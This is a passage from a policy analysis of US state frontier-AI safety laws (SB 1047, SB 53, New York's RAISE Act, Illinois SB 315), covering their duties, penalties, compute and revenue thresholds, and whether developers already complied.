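| After an incident | Report in 72 hours | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Continuously | Annual review, audit and compliance statement | Safety framework, summaries of internal-use risks, whistleblower protections | Framework and summaries; new disclosure statement every two years | Framework and audits from 2028; summaries, whistleblower protections, annual disclosure statement |
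| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first two rows matter most for the American lead. In both, SB 1047 would have imposed substantial safety duties, while the enacted laws require a registration form and rely on the company's own promises.

### SB 1047: conditions on training and release

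The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set requirements for a developer to meet before training a covered model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to include a testing procedure, the conditions for a shutdown, and rules specific enough for an outsider to check compliance.

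Companies could have reused much of this work on later models, probably including the shutdown system, so the first covered model would have faced the longest delay. The testing procedure would have been harder, because the company had to plan tests for a model that did not exist yet and consider how people might later modify it. Training could not have started until the protocol was ready. If a company rented a large computing cluster, the operator would also have had to identify the company and assess whether it planned to train a covered model.

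Once the model existed, SB 1047 also required the developer to assess whether it could cause or help cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

These conditions also covered the developer's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer that wanted a new model to write code for its successor would have had to finish the assessment first. That could have slowed research as well as sales, and the delays could have accumulated from one model to the next.

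Even under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a licence or an official's approval to release a model. But the bill didn't define "unreasonable risk", and the Attorney General could have challenged the developer's judgment in court and sought damages or an injunction that might have stopped a release. The court would have considered, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A cautious developer might well have held back a finished model while its lawyers worked out what a court would accept.

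The bill's penalties would have given a developer reason to be cautious. The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if its computing power cost more than $100 million. The maximum penalty was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or at least $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

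The final bill was somewhat milder than the one Andreessen Horowitz criticized in its letter of 2 August 2024. Legislators amended the bill twice after the letter, and the version they passed required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury.

The annual audits, due to start in 2026, were less likely to delay a model. The auditor would have checked the company's compliance once a year, and no release depended on the result. The Attorney General could still have asked for the unredacted report later and used it in a case against the company.

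SB 1047 clearly could have delayed both training and release, and people who predicted a delay had a reasonable argument, but nobody knows how many days it would have added.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He said it singled out the largest models and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" they performed, whether or not they made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and could change as the technology did.

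He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" but did not mention China or any other foreign competitor. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The veto is therefore weak evidence for the race objection. The companies' warnings about China may have influenced Newsom, but his stated reasons concerned whether the bill addressed the right risks. SB 53 does not resolve his complaint about context, since it also applies to large models regardless of how they are used. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it requires much less of the companies it covers.

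### SB 53: publish, report and keep your promises

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

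The transparency report is the only document SB 53 requires for a model's release. Every frontier developer must list a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A company should know all of this well before launch. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. They can include all this in the model card or system card that many developers already publish with a new model.

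The company must publish the report before or together with the model, so a late report delays the release. The length of the delay depends on how long the company takes to summarize its assessments once it has the results. SB 53 does not prescribe particular tests, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, but if a company's framework commits it to four weeks of testing, skipping those weeks is a violation.

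The company can still drop the commitment, as ARI noted, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the change with a justification. On a plain reading, it could change its testing policy, release a model the next day and publish the new policy weeks later, provided it did not mislead anyone in the meantime.

Most of the other duties run alongside development or begin after something has gone wrong:

- **Internal use.** Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule.
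- **Incidents.** A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- **Employees.** A developer may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for concerns and send the person who raised one a monthly update.

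An incident report only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, and does not have to withdraw the model or stop work while officials read the report.

SB 53 also addresses much of the worry about exposed secrets. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a rival could not obtain them with a records request. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Hackers could still steal confidential files from a state office, but that danger is much narrower than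 public disclosure.

A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Even the smallest company subject to the penalty has about $500 million in annual revenue, or $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost several times as much. Still, a fine of this size gives a company little reason to hold back a finished model, and the publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more.

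### New York: faster reports and a register

New York's amendment replaced the text its legislature had passed in June 2025 with one that mostly follows SB 53. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. A company that has to report the same incident in both states will in practice have to meet New York's shorter deadline. Its staff will have less time to investigate, but this shouldn't delay a model because the report is due after the incident.

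New York also requires registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model has a new owner.

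Filing a statement for the register is the only duty in New York's RAISE Act that applies before training. Gluck concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes obligations before training, which is right about safety measures but overlooks the register. The practical effect is small because the Act has no approval step or waiting period, and the statement describes the company rather than the model. After a hearing, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The company would also owe any unpaid share of the scheme's costs.

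The office's power to make rules could matter more in the long run. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. New York could therefore require more documents without a new vote in the legislature. That could add to companies' workload, though the additions the Act describes all concern information.

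Many summaries of the RAISE Act are out of date or mistaken. For example, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives a start date of 1 July 2027 and lists audits among the Act's duties. The amended Act starts on 1 January 2027 and does not require an audit, so anyone relying on that summary would overestimate the burden.

### Illinois: an annual audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois copies New York's 72-hour deadline, register and penalties, but requires companies to renew their disclosure statements every year.

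Its main addition is an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. A company that becomes a large developer after that date gets 90 days before the duty applies. Illinois's framework requirement also begins in 2028. Amendments moved the main deadline back from 2027 after recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, as WTTW News reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

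The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read these documents on its premises and forbidding copying or note-taking. The auditor reports on compliance, any material deviations and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

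The audit is annual and no release depends on it, so a company can launch a model while the auditors are still at work, and they have no power to stop the launch. The direct burden is the auditors' fee and the time staff spend answering questions. Those staff could include the safety researchers who test the next model.

The indirect effect could be larger. ARI complained that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. In Illinois, an auditor will check every year, so a company that cut a promised test short would risk having the omission published in the audit report. It could still revise its framework, but it would have to do so openly. The audit therefore makes a company's own promises more likely to delay a release. SB 1047's audit would have gone further by also requiring the auditor to check whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent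 critical harm.

### Whether a state can block a release

None of the three enacted laws lets a state block or postpone the release of a frontier model because it considers the model dangerous. None requires official approval, sets a waiting period or bans releases above some level of risk. New York's legislature included such a ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the amendment removed it.

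New York's amended statute does not let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief," although Gluck's comparison lists it among the available remedies. The difference is important because an injunction can stop a launch. Instead, a developer that violates the statute can owe a civil penalty of as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, although Gluck gives the second figure as $2 million in one place. SB 53 mentions injunctions only for employees whose employer has retaliated against them or tried to silence them.

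The registration rules come closest to blocking a release, since they forbid an unregistered large developer to deploy a model in New York or Illinois. A developer can remove that obstacle by filing its statement and paying its share. All three laws also leave other legal duties in place, so an Attorney General might try to stop a release under a broader statute. That power would exist without the frontier laws, but violating one of these laws could make the case easier to bring.

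Suppose a large developer finishes a model in March 2028 with its registrations up to date. Before release, it must complete the risk assessments its framework promises and publish the summaries. If its staff draft the report while engineers run the last tests, the laws may not delay the release. If they need three more days after the final results, d_US is three days, unless the company would have published a similar report anyway. Under SB 1047, the company would also have had to decide whether any unreasonable risk remained, knowing that the Attorney General could sue.

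### Equivalent federal standards

All three laws let a developer meet some state duties by following a federal standard, and they do so in much the same way. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules. If a developer declares that it will follow that standard, the state treats it as complying with those duties for as long as it follows the standard. If the developer then breaks the standard, it also violates the state law.

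California and New York let developers follow federal rules in place of state ones only for reporting critical safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster notes. Developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports under state law, even if Congress required much the same documents. New York also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they submit it to the federal government.

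Illinois gives compliance with a federal standard broader effect but sets stricter conditions. A developer that follows a qualifying standard can satisfy the whole Act to the extent the two overlap, but the standard must provide for both incident reports and independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's own. If Congress copied California's SB 53, the federal law could replace incident reporting to California. It probably could not do so in New York, because SB 53's 15-day deadline is much looser than New York's 72 hours. It would not qualify in Illinois because it would lack an audit requirement.

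State officials decide which federal rules count. In California and New York, agencies "may" designate a federal rule, so they could decline. The Illinois agency "shall" designate one, but it still has to judge whether the federal standard is equivalent. Morrison Foerster thinks these clauses may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly preempts the state laws.

A nonbinding standard, such as a guidance document, can qualify. In June 2026 the federal government created a voluntary scheme through which, according to CSIS, companies give officials access to models before release. The scheme does not appear to cover incident reports, so it would not meet the states' conditions.

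The clauses would probably do little to speed up a release in California or New York, because the reports they cover are due after an incident. Companies can avoid some duplication without them, since all three states accept a transparency report as part of a larger document. A developer can therefore publish one model card for all three and, if Congress ever asks for something similar, for the federal government.

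## Which companies the compute and revenue thresholds cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for the developer. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents, publish the basic transparency report and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need to have a safety framework or, in New York, to register.

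Summaries often omit the lower tier. CSIS, for example, describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by contrast, lists the duties of each tier separately. The civil penalties in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, apply only to large frontier developers, so there is little to enforce the lower tier's duties. In California, though, a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer of any size.

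The revenue test includes all revenue of every company under common control, wherever it is earned and whether or not it comes from AI. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all pass it easily through their other businesses, so whether they are covered depends only on compute. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027.

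SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing power cost over $100 million, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of such models. It had no revenue test, so a start-up with no sales that raised enough money to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to SB 1047. According to CSIS, it used the same compute and cost tests as SB 1047 and also covered models that cost at least $5 million and were made by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). CSIS thinks legislators probably added these distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1. The amendment removed them and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, replaced the old test for large developers with California's revenue test. The amendment therefore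 made the law lighter for American companies and removed the part most likely to cover a Chinese one.

### How to estimate training compute

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four more are used to work out how the parameter should change.

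N counts active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek's technical report for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. So

C = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

By an approximate formula, DeepSeek's original training used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the legal threshold. This figure leaves out later reinforcement learning, which the statutes count. But even if DeepSeek had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original training, the total would have been 6.6 × 10^24, about a fifteenth of the threshold.

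In the same report, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million, assuming it rented chips at $2 an hour. At the same price and efficiency, a run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data collection.

### The newest Chinese models

There is less information about Kimi K3.1 Pro. *KIMI之殇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives its size as about 3 trillion parameters. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. These are total parameters, but the formula uses active parameters. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out how many parameters are active, but not how many training tokens Moonshot used.

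We can still estimate how much training data a model of this size would need to reach 10^26 operations. The table assumes that each model activates about 5.5 percent of its parameters, the same share as DeepSeek-V3. It includes the two largest sizes because Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that ByteDance intends to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

| Total parameters | Active parameters at V3's share | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
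|---|---|---|
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 37 billion | 450 trillion |
| 3 trillion (about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 165 billion | 101 trillion |
| 5 trillion | 276 billion | 60 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 551 billion | 30 trillion |

On this assumption, Moonshot would have needed nearly seven times as much training data as DeepSeek used for V3 to reach the threshold. If it used 30 trillion tokens, roughly double V3's amount, the original training would have taken about 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would then have had to use more than twice as much compute as the original training for the model to qualify. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore probably below the threshold, but much closer to it than DeepSeek-V3 was. According to Huxiu, Moonshot is also short of computing power, and its research and paying customers compete for the same chips.

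DeepSeek V4 would qualify only if DeepSeek had increased its training compute about thirtyfold since V3, for example by using 5.5 times as many active parameters and 5.5 times as many tokens. At the industry growth rate that Andreessen Horowitz cited, 4.1-fold a year, that increase would take about 29 months, so DeepSeek would reach the threshold around May 2027. Its compute could grow faster than the industry's.

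Qwen4-Max is the hardest of the three to judge. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched it in November 2026 without releasing the weights, so outsiders can't determine how many active parameters it has either. Alibaba has far more money than Moonshot or DeepSeek, and could plausibly have exceeded the compute threshold without anyone outside the company knowing.

ByteDance's plans suggest that Chinese developers may not stay below the threshold for long. A model with 10 trillion parameters would reach it with about twice V3's training data. If state laws exempt Chinese companies today because their models are too small, that advantage could disappear within one or two model generations.

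### Why the public counts are too low

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models, produces the best-known count of models above the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

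That conclusion is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI can count a model only if there is enough public information to estimate its compute, and the leading companies have become secretive about this. The newest of the three models, Grok 4, came out in July 2025, ten months before the count. American developers released stronger models in those ten months, and it is very unlikely that none of them passed 10^26. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major laboratories to pass that threshold soon.

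Anthropic is a direct counterexample because it treats itself as covered by SB 53 even though none of its models is on the list. A company could comply with a law that didn't apply to it, but Anthropic knows its own training compute, which Epoch AI does not know.

Counts also vary with the method. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, whereas the figures CSIS quotes add up to about 18. Epoch AI looked for candidates using benchmark scores and, for image and video generators, user preferences and the developer's computing resources. These are sensible ways to spot a large model, but they can't establish whether it used 0.9 × 10^26 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the legal threshold lies between those figures.

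Compute estimates can also be wrong because the statutory definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered, although an estimate of the original training run alone would put it below the threshold.

### Company by company

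The next table applies both tests to the main developers. "Undisclosed" means the company has not published its training compute. The last column is a judgment based on the public evidence and considers only the thresholds, not whether a state could enforce its law against a company in China.

| Developer | Above 10^26 operations? | Above $500 million in revenue? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
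| OpenAI | Yes, by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| xAI | Yes, by Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Yes, with affiliates | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Undisclosed, but treats itself as covered | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Google DeepMind | Undisclosed, very probably yes | Yes, through Alphabet | Large frontier developer |
| Meta | Undisclosed, probably yes | Yes | Probably a large frontier developer |
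| Alibaba | Undisclosed for Qwen4-Max | Yes, through the group | Large frontier developer if above the compute line |
| ByteDance | Undisclosed | Yes, through the group | Large frontier developer if above the compute line |
| Tencent | Undisclosed | Yes, through the group | Large frontier developer if above the compute line |
| Moonshot AI | Undisclosed for Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably no | Unclear | Probably not covered |
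| DeepSeek | No for V3; V4 would need about 30 times as much | Unclear | Probably not covered |

The race objection's first condition, that the laws cover the leading American firms, appears to be met, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certainly all in the heavier tier. The table also gives some support to the claim that the laws burden Chinese rivals less, since the two companies behind the best-known open-weight Chinese models probably have no duties.

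It is unclear whether the independent Chinese companies meet the $500 million revenue threshold. Huxiu put the combined annualized revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third developer, Zhipu, at about $2 billion in August 2026, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one of the three Chinese companies must therefore be earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. But annualized revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so a fast-growing company can reach that rate long before it takes in $500 million in a calendar year. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would count too if the same person controls both.

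If Moonshot had crossed the compute threshold but not yet the revenue threshold, it would have only the lighter duties, while Anthropic would have to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments for a comparable model.

New York opened its online register on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the statute nor the state's announcement names a covered company. Official information should improve soon, because the state will publish a list of the large developers that file, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If Alibaba appears on the list, that will be good evidence that it has passed the 10^26 compute threshold. If it doesn't, it may be below the threshold or may not have filed.

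### Do the laws cover start-ups?

Very few start-ups will have any direct duties. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts someone else's model, or builds applications on it. Most AI start-ups fit this description.

Fine-tuning is a less obvious case. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adapts it with another 10^22. The adapted model is above the 10^26 threshold if the original training counts towards its total. But AGORA's text defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use", and the start-up has used only 10^22 operations, so on a plain reading it isn't covered.

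The laws could cover only the few start-ups that train enormous models from scratch. By the estimate above, such a company would have to spend about $170 million on a single training run. If it had little revenue, it would have only the lighter duties, which seem unlikely to stop a company that could afford the training run. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

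A successful start-up will eventually reach $500 million in revenue and enter the heavier tier. If it had no safety framework, it would have to write one and begin following it, which could be awkward, but it would be a very large company by then. A small laboratory could enter the heavier tier early if a rich company bought control of it, because the buyer's revenue would count. An ordinary minority investment would not have this effect.

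People who complain that these laws burden start-ups are therefore mostly mistaken about whom the laws cover. Their complaint was a much better argument against SB 1047, which had no revenue threshold. The laws could still hurt start-ups indirectly by delaying the models they build on, but that depends on how much the laws burden large developers.

### Staying under the line

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stop just below it. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5 percent and avoid every duty for that model. The state law would then have made an American model slightly less capable.

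The compute threshold is unlikely to make the companies that set the American lead train smaller models. They compete by training models well above it, and a company that wants to use 5 × 10^26 operations would have to give up 80 percent of its compute to stay below 10^26. Avoiding the requirement to publish some documents would not justify that loss. The incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest for companies slightly behind the frontier, whose next model would be close to it anyway.

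Few companies would turn away revenue to stay below $500 million. Splitting the business into subsidiaries wouldn't help, because the law combines the revenue of affiliates.

Distillation is a more realistic way around the compute test. A company could train a very large "teacher" model for its own use, then use its outputs to train a smaller model that it sells to the public. The statutes count compute from a model's original training run and later modifications, but they don't mention compute used to train a separate teacher, so the smaller model might not need a transparency report. A large developer would still have to cover the teacher in its safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use.

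If companies were avoiding the threshold on a large scale, an unusual number of models would probably fall just below 10^26. The public data can't show whether they do, because the count of around fifteen models covers the whole tenfold range from 10^25 to 10^26, and the compute estimates for individual models are too rough to show whether any developer stopped at 9.9 × 10^25.

### Compute is a poor measure of capability

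As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold comes to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A fixed threshold also misses some powerful models, because more efficient methods let developers build them with less compute.

According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the working group Newsom convened criticized fixed thresholds as both too narrow and too broad. They can miss a small model that helps someone write malware while covering a larger one that only does business analytics. Singer and Phillips-Robins give DeepSeek as a real example. Its models fell below the threshold, even though tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American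 ones.

Efficiency gains matter to the race objection because they tend to favor whoever arrives second. Suppose an American company needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations to reach some level of capability, and a Chinese company later reaches the same level using 8 × 10^25. The law covers only the American model, although the two are equally capable. In the notation used earlier, d_US could be above zero while d_CN is zero.

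General progress over so short a lead would not produce a gap of that size. If it halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, the Chinese company would need about 11 percent less after 64 days, or 1.33 × 10^26 operations, and the law would still cover its model. To get below the threshold, the company would need unusually efficient methods or ones that drew on American models, for instance through distillation. A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a strong incentive to find such methods whatever California does.

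California's legislature deliberately accepted some of this imbalance. In SB 53's findings, it expressed concern about risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Legislators were presumably thinking of small American companies, but most Chinese developers are behind the frontier too. The legislature also acknowledged that models from such companies may become dangerous later and need further legislation.

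### California's review of the definitions

California has a slow process for keeping its thresholds up to date. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a safeguard against the law gradually covering more companies than intended.

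The department can only make recommendations, so changing a threshold would take a new law. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the annual report. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold, CSIS notes.

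The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. It must also align its definitions with any federal ones where that suits the law's purposes. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria because a company plans its training run in advance and can count the operations. The count is hard for outsiders to check, however, as the uncertainty about Qwen4-Max shows. A test based on capability would track danger more closely, but a company might not know whether its model qualified until training ended.

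*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and his co-authors, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. That choice could also change how the law affects American developers relative to Chinese ones. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would exempt companies that are behind, many of them Chinese, and might leave only the American leaders covered. Lowering it to 10^25, as some have proposed, would probably bring in Kimi K3.1 Pro, although DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below it by a factor of three.

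## Developers' statements that they already met the requirements

If the leading American companies already did what SB 53 requires, the law does little to slow them relative to Chinese developers. The most direct claim that they did came from Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025 and said it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy first published in 2023, and the system cards it releases with new models, which describe the models' abilities, tests and risks. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft took similar approaches.

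Legislators had just cut back the bill that Anthropic was describing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they had dropped independent audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies send their assessments of internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. The law therefore resembles existing practice partly because legislators removed much of what differed from it.

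### What each company said

Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes much of the framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

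Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that can go beyond the law. The law penalizes broken promises in the framework it requires, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably isn't enforceable in the same way. A company can therefore put its firmest promises in the required framework and its more ambitious ones elsewhere, which limits how much the law can delay it.

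In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". But he also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors.

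Both claims can be true if the burden comes from doing similar work twice. But Lehane didn't name two duties that conflicted or a model that California's rules would delay. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) conceded that "large firms can absorb those costs" and asked the state to exempt smaller developers. That weakens the argument that state laws slow American developers relative to Chinese ones, because America's lead depends on large firms. California did not adopt Lehane's proposal, so signing the European Code doesn't excuse a company from any duty under SB 53.

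It is not entirely clear how hard OpenAI fought SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recorded no public stance from the company in *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the law. OpenAI supported it only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

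xAI made the plainest claim of compliance. xAI (2025) stated in a framework dated 30 December that the document "complies with" SB 53. It set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. Much of the rest described what xAI "may" do.

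Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates its first version to May 2024, sixteen months before Newsom signed SB 53. Google has revised it three times since, most recently in April 2026. However, Google did not champion the bill. According to the Future of Life Institute, TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed SB 53 because it considered the scope too broad and feared that disclosures could expose trade secrets.

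Meta took no public stance on SB 53, but opposed New York's RAISE Act through several groups it belonged to or worked with. An industry group with ties to Google also opposed the Act. Both were responding to a more demanding version that New York later amended. Microsoft and Meta had each published a safety policy before SB 53 took effect. This supports what Anthropic and Wiener said about the industry, but a published policy is not a statement that the company already met the law.

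### The commitments made in Seoul and Brussels

Most of these policies are based on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published one by then.

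The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so a company that ignored them risked only its reputation. The European Code of Practice carries more weight because companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is also more specific than SB 53 in some respects. METR quotes a measure that requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds, but doesn't specify what they should look like.

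*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, explains that companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the European rules, whereas California's SB 53 requires a less detailed version that anyone can read. A company that has complied with the European rules still has to decide what it can safely publish, but it shouldn't need to repeat the risk assessment.

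xAI shows how far the two can overlap. In June 2026 it replaced its December framework with one built around the European Code's terms and risk categories, as xAI (2026) acknowledges in footnotes. The new version promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. But its sections on biological weapons, loss of control and risk acceptance no longer contain the two numerical conditions. Instead, xAI will release a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". So within six months of SB 53 taking effect, a large developer had replaced specific promises with a general one.

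### What was already normal and what was new

The next table compares SB 53's main duties with what companies did before 2026. The counts come from METR's comparison of the twelve policies.

| Duty under SB 53 | Existing practice | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Twelve companies had published safety policies | Required subjects, and a penalty for breaking the framework |
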